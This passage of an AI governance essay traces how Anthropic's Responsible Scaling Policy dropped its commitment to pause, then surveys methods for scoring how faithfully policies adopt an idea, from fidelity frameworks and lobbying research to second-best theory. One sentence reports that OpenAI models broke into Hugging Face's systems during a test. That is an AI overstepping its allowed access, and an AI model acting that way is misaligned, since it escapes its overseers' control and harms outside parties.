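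The same version no longer required Anthropic to give an unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. It also promised to disclose when it had removed something from the public version.

In the latest wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy does not cover. Each change since the "extreme emergency" of 2023 had an explanation, but together the changes are large. In 2023 Anthropic had to justify continuing without adequate safeguards, and now it mostly has to convince itself that stopping is justified.

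### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea and, according to Williams and Freund, later led the development of version 3.0. He says the idea had three main goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

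Karnofsky thought the old policy worked where its goals were achievable. Protecting against jailbreaks required many teams to cooperate, and the prospect of missing ASL-3 made them do it. But the next level seemed to require protection against theft by states, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. In his view, this requirement encouraged desperate projects rather than motivating staff. It also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have such serious consequences.

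He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that if Anthropic had stopped all development on such evidence, governments might have seen the pause as a false alarm.

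This is a good argument against expecting one company's pause to persuade the world, but it is less convincing as an argument that the commitment was unnecessary for the first goal. The work on jailbreaks succeeded while the policy still carried the threat of a pause, and it is hard to know whether staff would have worked as urgently towards a public goal without that threat. The goal Anthropic completed in October suggests that a Roadmap can also motivate people, but that goal was a research project that did not obviously conflict with selling the product.

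### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option because using the exception would have encouraged the company to claim that its models added little risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

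They still objected that a company that pauses sends a credible signal that the danger is serious, while one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway will get much less attention. They feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitment but not the reports. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

Anthropic has since done so. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In November he proposed that the law could prevent companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he prefers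 this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for building safer technology. His proposal is essentially the old commitment to pause, except that a government would impose it on all companies.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promise, but insisted that it had made a promise and broken it. He said people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made Anthropic harder to trust and future coordination between AI companies and governments more difficult. He also rejected the idea that the change only made the old exception clearer. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, while the third version allows Anthropic to be the first to pass one.

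Anthropic faced renewed criticism when it went public on 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had published a statement days earlier saying Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

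### A pause without a commitment

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic did postpone the first stage of a model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable ones.

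In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and sacrificed something important to do so. It is debatable whether six weeks qualifies. Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues. Both could be right, since a delay can be expensive for a company without slowing the field much.

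The pauses are evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it would never accept a pause. But they do not replace the commitment, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 policy, an outsider who knew the test results could have said when a pause was due. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but outsiders cannot check whether it still believes this.

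Other developers have also paused without following a published threshold. The idea in 2023 was to pause before a serious incident, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

### Which version is the original?

Judged against the texts of 2023, the EU code is more faithful to responsible scaling than Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of the policy withdraws the commitment to pause, which Measure 4.2 of the code keeps without using the name "responsible scaling". Anthropic helped create the idea and still publishes a policy under the original name, but the 2023 texts remain the right baseline for asking what happened to the idea, because rewriting a policy only changes what a company promises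 from then on.

Whether the commitment to pause was essential depends on the policy's purpose. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Without a pause, that commitment becomes only an intention. The policy could still serve Karnofsky's three goals, but he set them out in this form only in 2026, to explain the change. Anthropic's earlier description is therefore better evidence of the policy's original purpose, even though Karnofsky was there when the idea took shape.

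METR's 2023 text allowed a company to continue under pressure from reckless competitors if it openly admitted the danger. The essential component was therefore a pause with a narrow exception. Version 3.0 keeps part of that exception by requiring Risk Reports to disclose significant risks, but it has largely dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's experience might still persuade a regulator that the original idea was flawed. But Anthropic's central argument is that a company cannot safely pause alone, which does not apply in the same way to a rule that also binds its competitors. The argument has some force in Europe only because developers elsewhere may not follow the code. If the EU removed Measure 4.2 to match version 3.0, it would give up the kind of rule that Amodei now wants governments to adopt.

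The choice of baseline also affects how the American laws look. SB 53 lacks a pause when compared with the 2023 policies, but lacks very little when compared with version 3.4. Against that later version, the EU code also seems to add a strict requirement of its own. A researcher who used Anthropic's latest policy as the standard would conclude that California's law had moved closer to responsible scaling since February 2026, even though the legislature had not amended it.

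## Methods for scoring how faithfully an idea was adopted

Researchers in several fields measure how closely a result matches what somebody proposed or promised. Health researchers check whether clinics deliver a treatment as its designers intended. Political scientists compare laws with lobbyists' demands or search laws for passages copied from earlier bills. AI policy researchers grade companies' safety policies and conduct. Nobody designed these methods to score how faithfully a government adopts an idea about AI, but parts of them are useful for that. Each method works only if someone has already settled what the idea requires, which is often harder than the scoring.

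### Implementation fidelity in health research

Suppose a clinic runs a parenting course and the children's behaviour does not improve. The course may be ineffective, or the clinic may have taught only half of it. Health researchers measure *implementation fidelity*, the degree to which people deliver a programme as its designers intended, partly to tell these explanations apart.

Earlier researchers had listed five things to measure but disagreed about whether measuring just one was enough. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) proposed in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* that fidelity means only adherence to the design, which they divided into content, coverage, frequency and duration. Other factors, such as the programme's complexity, staff training, teaching quality and participants' enthusiasm, help explain why adherence is high or low.

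An evaluator scores adherence by comparing what staff did with what the design prescribes. Carroll and colleagues describe a 13-session course for parents in stepfamilies, with separate materials for each session. Trained coders watched videotaped sessions and scored how closely the teachers followed the design. In a residential programme for adolescents with drug problems, staff logged the hours they spent on each activity. They delivered only about half the hours the design required.

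The four parts of adherence apply fairly well to policy. For an audit of AI models, content is what the tester examines, coverage is which models the rules apply to, frequency is how often the tester must return, and duration is how long each test lasts. Research on clinical guidelines found that general practitioners were almost twice as likely to follow detailed, clear recommendations as vague ones. The same may be true of policy, so researchers who write vague proposals should perhaps expect less faithful adoption.

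Health researchers' method for identifying essential components is harder to transfer to AI policy. Carroll and colleagues recommend collecting data from many deliveries of the same programme and checking which components go with better outcomes. They say that if nobody knows which components are essential, evaluators should require fidelity to the whole programme. But a parenting course may run in hundreds of places, whereas only a few jurisdictions have adopted any given idea about advanced AI. The catastrophes that many of these ideas are meant to prevent are also too rare to provide useful outcome data. Anyone scoring AI policy therefore has to identify the essential components from the reasons given in the original text.

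The framework is also incomplete in practice. Most of the studies Carroll and colleagues reviewed scored only adherence, so they could show that fidelity was low but not explain why. A later evaluation, *A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people*, used a modified version of the framework. It left out how fully the designers had described the programme, partly because it found no clear guidance on applying this factor, which may be the most important one for policy ideas.

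Some evaluators set a minimum for each component instead of measuring everything. *Evaluating the implementation fidelity to a successful nurse-led model (INTERCARE)* examines a programme to reduce unplanned hospital stays among nursing home residents. It defines fidelity as meeting minimal requirements for each core element. A reader of policy documents can do something similar.

### Recording each change separately

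An adherence score shows how much of a programme survived but not who changed it or why. Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019), in *The FRAME*, offer a scheme for recording this. They examined 170 articles about adapted programmes, along with interviews with 55 mental health providers and administrators, and presented their draft to researchers and practitioners for comment. The scheme has eight headings, which a coder fills in for every change. Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause might look like this:

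| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| When the change happened | February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy |
| Planned or improvised | Planned |
| Who decided | Anthropic |
| What changed | The rule on when to stop training and releasing models |
| Who it affects | One company |
| Kind of change | Removal, with public reports and goals in place of the rule |
| Consistent with fidelity | No, if the pause was essential |
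| Reason | Anthropic's argument that careful companies cannot safely pause alone |

The scheme records the reason for a change separately from its effect on fidelity. A coder can accept that Anthropic had a good reason and still record that the change removed a core element. When no theory or evidence shows whether an element is core, the coder enters "unknown". Stirman and colleagues also cite a proposal to define core elements by their function, so that a different activity with the same function would count as faithful.

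The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on a full description of the original. Stirman and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to detect changes reliably if nobody has described a programme thoroughly. Many ideas about AI began as a few pages in a report or a forum post, so coders will often have this problem.

The results also depend on who does the coding. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* lists 32 changes, under the eight headings, to a course for people looking after relatives with dementia. The team that adapted the course also coded the changes, and classified all 32 as consistent with fidelity. They may have been right, but few teams would want to report that their own changes had damaged a programme. Stirman and colleagues note that people who deliver a programme may not realise they are modifying it, and call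 direct observation the "gold standard" for coding fidelity. For policy, the equivalent is coding by someone who had no part in writing either the proposal or the law.

### Preference attainment in lobbying research

Political scientists who study lobbying compare what a group wanted with what it got. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls this *preference attainment*. He contrasts it with process-tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs each step from a group's lobbying to the final decision, and with "attributed influence", in which the researcher asks lobbyists or observers who had influence. Preference attainment can reveal success even when the lobbying was secret, because it requires only the group's position and the outcome.

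Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, applied the method to 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, they asked Commission officials to divide each proposal into separate issues and to place everyone's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The officials also placed the final outcome and the *reversion point*, which is where policy would have ended up without a new law. This produced 112 issues and 1,043 positions of companies, campaign groups and other organisations. For each organisation, Dür and colleagues then calculated

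success = |ideal − reversion point| − |ideal − outcome|

where the vertical bars mean the distance between two points. One issue was how much noise car tyres could make. Manufacturers wanted no stricter limit, which put both their ideal and the reversion point at 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tyres, at 100. An official placed the outcome at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

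Across all issues, citizen groups scored an average of 25.16 and business groups −1.82. Dür and colleagues checked 251 of the positions against documents the groups had submitted to the Commission. The two sources matched closely, with a score of 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers can also estimate positions without interviews. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, Klüver (2009) proposes using computer text analysis to compare groups' policy positions with the final policy. This lets researchers study many more groups, but such methods usually rely on patterns of word use, so they can miss a small change in wording that reverses what a rule requires.

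The usual objection to preference attainment is that a group may get what it wants by luck. Dür and colleagues accept this and say they measure success rather than influence. The objection matters less for fidelity, since a law can be faithful to an idea even if its drafters had never heard of the idea's author. Groups may also misstate what they want for tactical reasons. Scoring fidelity against the published proposal largely avoids this problem, since its authors' private hopes don't affect the score.

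The main problem with using this method here is that a position on a line can represent only one issue. A proposal for AI audits includes a tester, a deadline and a power to stop releases, and a law may keep one of these and drop another. A researcher can split the proposal into several issues, but then has to decide how much each one matters. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on 20% of issues and loses on 80%. The group may have won everything it really cared about, even though the percentages make it look weak.

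### Text reuse in legislation

Bills that become law in the US Congress often include language from other bills that failed. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used a method from genetics to find such cases. They collected every version of every bill introduced in Congress in 2009 and 2010 and divided them into 119,704 sections. There were 7.2 billion pairs of sections to compare, so they first ran a quick search for shared ten-word sequences, which narrowed the pairs to about 1.6 million.

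A program then looked for the best match between the two texts in each pair. It added 2 points for every matching character and subtracted 1 for a mismatch. Where one text had extra words, it subtracted 5 points for the gap and another half a point for each character in it. To set the minimum score for a shared idea, Wilkerson and colleagues judged 3,400 matches by hand with an assistant. They chose 1,046 points, which requires at least 523 matching characters. They also removed standard clauses, such as requirements that an agency write a report, because these appear in many unrelated bills.

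In tests, the method found 97.3% of the shared ideas that human readers had identified. Only 65% of the matches it flagged were real, mostly because the filter let some standard clauses through. Wilkerson and colleagues then improved the filter. They applied the method to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, and found that 312 of its 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills had become law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although every Republican in Congress opposed the reform. The official list of bills related to the act has only 13 entries, and five of those were not sources of its ideas.

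This method is impressive at finding uptake that nobody acknowledged, but it is a poor test of fidelity because a few words can change a duty without affecting the score much. Suppose a proposal includes the sentence "The developer will let outside experts test the model", and a law copies the whole passage but writes "will use best efforts to let". The added 20 characters, counting spaces, lower the score by about 15 points. A passage of 600 characters would still score about 1,185, well above the threshold, although the developer no longer has to let anyone test the model. The final filter would not help either, because it keeps only passages that contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", and treats "may" the same as "shall".

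The study's example of a match shows the same problem in reverse. A Senate bill required employers to "make reasonable efforts to provide a place", other than a bathroom, where employees could express breast milk. The final act requires employers to provide the place. Wilkerson and colleagues considered this clearly the same policy idea, which is correct for tracing where a provision came from. But the two versions differ for an employee whose employer tried and failed to find a room, because only the final act requires the employer to provide one.

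The method also misses ideas that drafters have put into their own words. It would probably not connect the EU code's rule against continuing with unacceptable risks to the responsible scaling policies of 2023, though their substance is similar. With a lower threshold for shorter passages, it might well connect the code's definition of an attacker to RAND's report, because the wording is close.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used a similar method on about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. They found that text reuse was a good signal of similar policies. For example, bills that an association of state legislatures had classified as covering the same policy shared a lot of text. But they describe the score as a summary that cannot separate aspects of a policy such as its subject, political direction and specificity. They add that officials in different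 states will probably carry out identical laws differently.

Text reuse is therefore most useful at the start of a study, to find passages that a person should then read.

### Rubrics for AI commitments

A rubric is a list of criteria with rules for awarding marks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria for frontier safety policies, including whether a policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders examine it. Graders use 21 more specific indicators to grade a policy from A to F on each criterion.

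Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, or they could compare their grades in a workshop and then revise them. An auditor with access to confidential documents and staff could also do the grading. The paper includes only sample grades for unnamed policies, so it does not show whether real graders would agree. Alaga and colleagues expect some inconsistency, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. Two careful people could also easily disagree about whether a policy "partially satisfies" a criterion, which earns a D, or "minimally satisfies" it, which earns an E. Alaga and colleagues give all seven criteria the same weight, although they doubt that the criteria are equally important.

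*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria for how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores measure how closely companies follow established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from which Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria. They don't measure fidelity to the 2023 idea of responsible scaling. A company that copied that idea exactly could still score badly, because the idea left out much of what those industries do. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. The scores also apply to what companies had written by December 2025. Two months later Anthropic, which had come first, withdrew its commitment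 to pause.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring fidelity. It scores 16 companies on eight commitments, made from July 2023 onward, on matters such as testing, security and research on social risks. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their exact words. With the help of an AI search tool, they looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024, and two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

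Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 if they could not find public evidence that it had kept a commitment. But most of the commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% for protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores support the lower figure. Both averages show how little companies disclosed and may understate how much they did to protect model weights.

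The highest average, 92%, was for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies did not make models that produce either, and most of them passed automatically, so their scores do not measure commitment. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study with the same ranking, where companies showed the "highest commitment" to such measures and the lowest to protecting weights. The ranking is still sound, because the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, more than for any other commitment.

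The overall scores also contain weights that nobody chose deliberately. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23% of a company's total, while rewards for reporting security flaws, with two, make up 7%.

### A component score

The following score combines the useful parts of these methods. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real policies.

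A reader begins with the original text and lists the idea's components before looking at the policy. Each component gets a weight that reflects its importance to the stated purpose, and the weights add up to 1. The reader also marks any component that is essential. Then the reader compares the policy with the list and rates each component 1 if the policy keeps it, 0.5 if the policy keeps part of it, and 0 if it is missing. The score, *F*, is the sum of each weight times its rating:

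*F* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

If an essential component has a rating of 0, however, *F* is 0 whatever the other ratings are.

The table applies this to the hypothetical proposal for "release audits", which are meant to keep dangerous models from reaching the public. For simplicity, it combines the models covered and the dangers tested into one component.

| Component of the proposal | Weight | What the law does | Rating | Weight × rating |
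|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the largest models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | 0.2 | The same | 1 | 0.20 |
| Tester is independent of the developer | 0.2 | The same | 1 | 0.20 |
| Tester has 60 days before release | 0.2 | Gives 30 days | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Developer may not release a dangerous model until it has fixed the problem | 0.3 | Developer must only "consider" the results | 0 | 0.00 |
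| Tester publishes a summary | 0.1 | Only the regulator receives it | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.55, or 0.60 with equal weights of 0.2. But the power to stop a release is essential to the proposal's purpose, so the law's score is 0.

A plain sum can hide the most important fact about a law. Suppose another law keeps the full summary and half of everything else, including a limited power to delay releases. Its components also add up to 0.55 (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10). Unlike the law in the table, it can delay a dangerous model, so under the rule about essential components it scores 0.55 and the law in the table scores 0.

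Under the rule, a reader can also reduce a score to zero by calling one component essential, so it is best to publish *F* both with and without the rule. It also helps to show how much the score depends on the other weights. If the other weights were scaled in proportion, giving the power to stop releases a weight of 0.1 would raise the sum in the table to 0.71, and a weight of 0.5 would lower it to 0.39. If two policies change places within such a range, their ranking depends mostly on the weights.

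The label doesn't count towards *F*. If it did, a ministry could earn marks for the name alone, and a law that kept every component under another name would lose marks. The reader records separately whether the law uses the term "release audit".

Readers need rules for a few cases before they start scoring. If a component cannot apply to a policy, the reader should leave it out and increase the other weights in proportion, which avoids the automatic passes in the White House study. If the policy is stricter than the proposal, the component gets a 1 and a note, because extra strictness in one place should not make up for a loss in another. A rating of 0.5 could cover both 50 days and five, although five days might be too few to test anything. The reader can set a minimum beforehand, as the nursing home researchers did, and give a 0 to anything below it.

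### How the baseline changes the result

The same policy can count as a gain or a loss depending on what the reader compares it with. On a scale where 0 is the status quo, with no law, and 100 is everything an institute proposed, a first draft might score 80 and the final text 50. The final text is then 50 points above the status quo, 30 below the draft, and 50 below the institute's proposal.

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with the status quo shows how far policy moved, and the comparison with the draft shows what changed during the negotiations. Only the comparison with the proposal measures fidelity. An institute that wants to impress its funders will prefer the first comparison, while a campaigner who says lobbyists gutted the law will prefer the second.

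The lobbying study shows with real data how much this can matter. The final outcome was closer to the typical business position than to the typical citizen group's, so business did better on distance alone. But business groups mostly wanted to keep existing policy, and many of the laws moved away from it. Citizen groups started much further from what they wanted and gained far more. Dür and colleagues chose the reversion point as their baseline, rather than the Commission's proposal, because they wanted to assess the whole legislative process.

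The status quo can be hard to establish because it includes what would have happened without the new law. Dür and colleagues lacked a reversion point for 11 of their 112 issues, even though they had interviewed officials who worked on the proposals. This could be even harder for AI policy. If a company would have hired outside testers anyway, a law that requires them changes little in practice, even if it follows a proposal faithfully.

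### Whether two readers agree

A score is not worth much if another careful reader would give a very different one. Suppose two coders independently judge whether a policy kept or lost each of 20 components:

| | Coder B: kept | Coder B: lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: kept** | 10 | 2 |
| **Coder A: lost** | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 components, or 80%. But they would agree on some even if they were guessing. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this. Each coder judged 12 components kept (60%) and 8 lost (40%). If they had made these judgments at random, both would have said "kept" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the components and "lost" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would have agreed 52% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

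κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.58 is moderate agreement. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 components, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95.

The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. If the coders had agreed that 15 components were kept and one was lost, but disagreed on the other four, with each coder marking two of them as kept, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would be about 0.22. In the study of congressional bills, the coders agreed more than 90% of the time about whether a match contained a shared idea. But only about 16% of the matches contained one, so two coders guessing at that rate would have agreed on 73%.

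Wang and colleagues reported that their two coders initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), which they called "substantial", but they did not report kappa. If each coder gave a 1 about 53% of the time, the final average, kappa would be about 0.51, a little lower than in the example with 20 components. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, the companies' promise to work on "protecting children" could refer to the images a model produces or to the age of its users.

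Disagreement between coders shows which parts of an original text are too vague to score, so the coders should publish their first ratings as well as the ones they settle on after discussion. For ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, they can measure agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a difference between 0 and 1 as more serious than one between 0.5 and 1. But a high kappa does not show that the ratings are right. Two coders who work for the institute that wrote a proposal might agree perfectly because they share a bias.

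### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a fidelity score should list each component with its rating and the passage of the original text that supports including it. Readers can then see what a policy dropped, which is usually more informative than the total. They also need the weights, so they can recalculate the score if they disagree about what matters.

Scorers should state which version of the original idea they are using as the baseline. The label "responsible scaling" is too vague, because Anthropic's 2023 policy and its July 2026 policy would give very different results. Scorers should also give the date of the adopted policy, because legislators and companies keep revising their texts.

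Scorers should state whether they are rating text or practice. Stelling and colleagues rated what companies had written, Wang and colleagues rated what companies said publicly about their actions, and health researchers try to observe what staff do. For example, a law that requires independent testers would score 1 for text, but 0 for practice if the regulator approves a tester that the developer owns. An average of 0.5 would describe neither, so it is better to report the two scores separately.

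For the law on release audits, a full entry could read: "We compared the text as passed in March 2027 with the institute's paper of 2026. The law keeps the label. *F* = 0, because developers may release a model that fails its audit. Without the rule on essential components, *F* would be 0.55, or 0.39 to 0.71 under other weights. Two outside coders rated the text, with agreement of κ = 0.58. Practice has not yet been rated." A table would then list the components and their ratings, so that a critic could see exactly which judgment to dispute. High fidelity would not prove that the law was good.

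## Whether an altered adoption is a success

An altered adoption can do a lot of good, and a fairly faithful one can do harm. People who assume that lower fidelity means lower value are relying on an argument like this:

- *Quality:* Every component of the original does good wherever a government adopts it.
- *Proportion:* A version that keeps 60% of the substance has 60% of the original's effect.
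- *Alternative:* If the government had not adopted this version, it would have done nothing.
- *Conclusion:* The value of an adoption is its fidelity multiplied by the value of the original.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three premises are often false.

### Adopters who improve an idea

Researchers who study how new practices spread call the changes that users make *reinvention*. *Re-invention in the innovation process* (Rice and Rogers, 1980) studied it in Dial-A-Ride, a service in which small buses with flexible routes feed regular bus lines, and classified the influences on reinvention by their source and by whether the change was intentional. Intention matters in policy too, because a drafter who gives testers more time after 60 days proved too short has probably improved the proposal, while losing a clause by accident would improve it only by luck.

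The evidence on whether reinvention improves results is mixed. *Improving care for elderly patients living with polypharmacy*, the protocol for a medical trial, cites a study of quality standards in businesses, which found that performance improved more in organisations that successfully reinvented the standards. But *A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity* cites a review of 25 years of research in fields such as drug treatment and education. The review concluded that nobody yet knew when adaptation helps a programme and when it makes the programme less effective.

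Copying an idea exactly can also preserve its mistakes. Missouri's legislature once passed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute because lawmakers had copied the error from an interest group's model bill. The governor vetoed it. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018), which describes this case, compared the texts of nearly 400 state bills on 12 policies. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more text from earlier adopters, probably because they could not afford enough staff to rewrite it. A close copy may therefore show only that lawmakers lacked the time to check whether the proposal suited their state.

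Foreign ideas may need more extensive changes before anyone accepts them. *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) calls this *localization*. Local people "prune" the parts of an outside idea that do not fit their own beliefs and practices, and attach the rest to something they already accept.

One of Acharya's cases is "common security", an idea from a 1982 report by an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its four main features were that states should stop relying on a balance of power, include their adversaries in security arrangements, build confidence through measures such as arms control, and recognise that domestic politics affects international security. From 1986, Soviet, Canadian and Australian politicians proposed an Asian institution based on this idea, modelled on a European one with binding obligations and intrusive inspections. The Association of Southeast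 Asian Nations (ASEAN) feared that this would undermine its informal way of working.

Scholars and think tanks, many of them from the region, then turned the idea into "cooperative security". Their version still included adversaries and rejected deterrence, but it dropped the legally binding measures and the link to domestic politics. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with voluntary confidence-building measures. Its members included China and the United States, which had both been wary of such a body at first.

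If each of the four features has equal weight, and the voluntary measures count as half of the third, the fidelity score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.6. The original version had been unacceptable to ASEAN. A later proposal to relax ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' domestic affairs left much less room for this kind of adjustment and produced only weak policy instruments.

This is good evidence that pruning can get an idea adopted, but weaker evidence that the pruned idea works. Acharya measured success by changes in institutions, such as new tasks and members, not by whether the forum made war less likely. He also says pruning should leave an idea's core attributes intact. Anyone who thought common security depended on inspections would say ASEAN had removed a core attribute.

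### When keeping more makes things worse

The economic theory of second best, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, gives a reason to doubt that a version with more of the right components is always better. Suppose an economy would be efficient if it met a set of conditions. If one condition cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even though it is still possible.

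Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, illustrates this with a small country that produces one good and imports two others, say wine and cloth. The ideal is to have no tariffs. Suppose the government cannot remove a 100% tariff on wine. Whether it should still abolish the tariff on cloth depends on how people use the three goods. If all three are substitutes, the best tariff on cloth is between zero and 100%.

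The model gives exact figures if consumers spend a third of their money on each good and the government returns the tariff revenue to them. With real income under free trade set at 100, and the 100% tariff on wine still in place, the results are:

| Tariff on cloth | Real income |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95.2 |
| 33% | 96.1 |
| 100% | 94.5 |

Without a tariff on cloth, people buy too much cloth and too little wine. A moderate tariff corrects some of this imbalance, so abolishing it would leave people slightly poorer, even though it would meet one more condition of the ideal.

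Components of a policy can interact in the same way. Suppose a law on release audits lets developers choose their own subsidiaries as testers but still requires a published summary. The public then reads reassuring summaries from testers who have strong reasons to be lenient, which is the kind of false assurance Haddon-Cave called paper safety. Dropping the summary as well would make the law less faithful to the original idea, but it might make people safer because they would not trust a model because of a worthless audit.

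The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, quoted in *The Epistemology of Second Best* (2022), calls it a *fallacy of division* to assume that each part of an institution should take its ideal value just because the whole would be best if every part did. A religious freedom law in Indiana shows how this assumption can fail. According to Hansen and colleagues, the law combined borrowed provisions, one defining corporations as people and another allowing religious freedom as a defence in cases that did not involve the government. Together they let businesses legally discriminate against LGBT customers and employees, and lawmakers quickly amended the law.

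Philosophers use the term *fallacy of approximation* for the mistake of assuming that an option must be nearly as desirable as the ideal because it has similar features (*What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, 2024). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests an exception. If the features are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the achievable option closest to the ideal is plausibly the best one. Few components of an AI policy meet this condition. For example, a 60-day testing period is valuable only if it helps someone find a danger, which depends on who does the testing and what happens afterwards.

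Scholars disagree about how far the theory counts against fidelity. Some components hardly interact. Lipsey accepts that the theory does not apply where parts of an economy are truly separate, though he knows of few demonstrated cases. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as suitable for blackboard demonstrations but not for analysing public issues. Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, argues that the theory does not in general refute the view that reformers should aim at an ideal, although it means they must study causes and effects.

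The economist Ng argued for generally following the ideal rule even when nobody knows how the parts interact. If each further step away from the rule does more damage than the last, a policymaker who deviates in a random direction risks losing more than they could gain. Lipsey replies that the damage does not always grow this way. In the tariff model, beyond some point each increase does less harm than the one before. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* concludes that under more realistic assumptions there is no general presumption for any policy, including the status quo.

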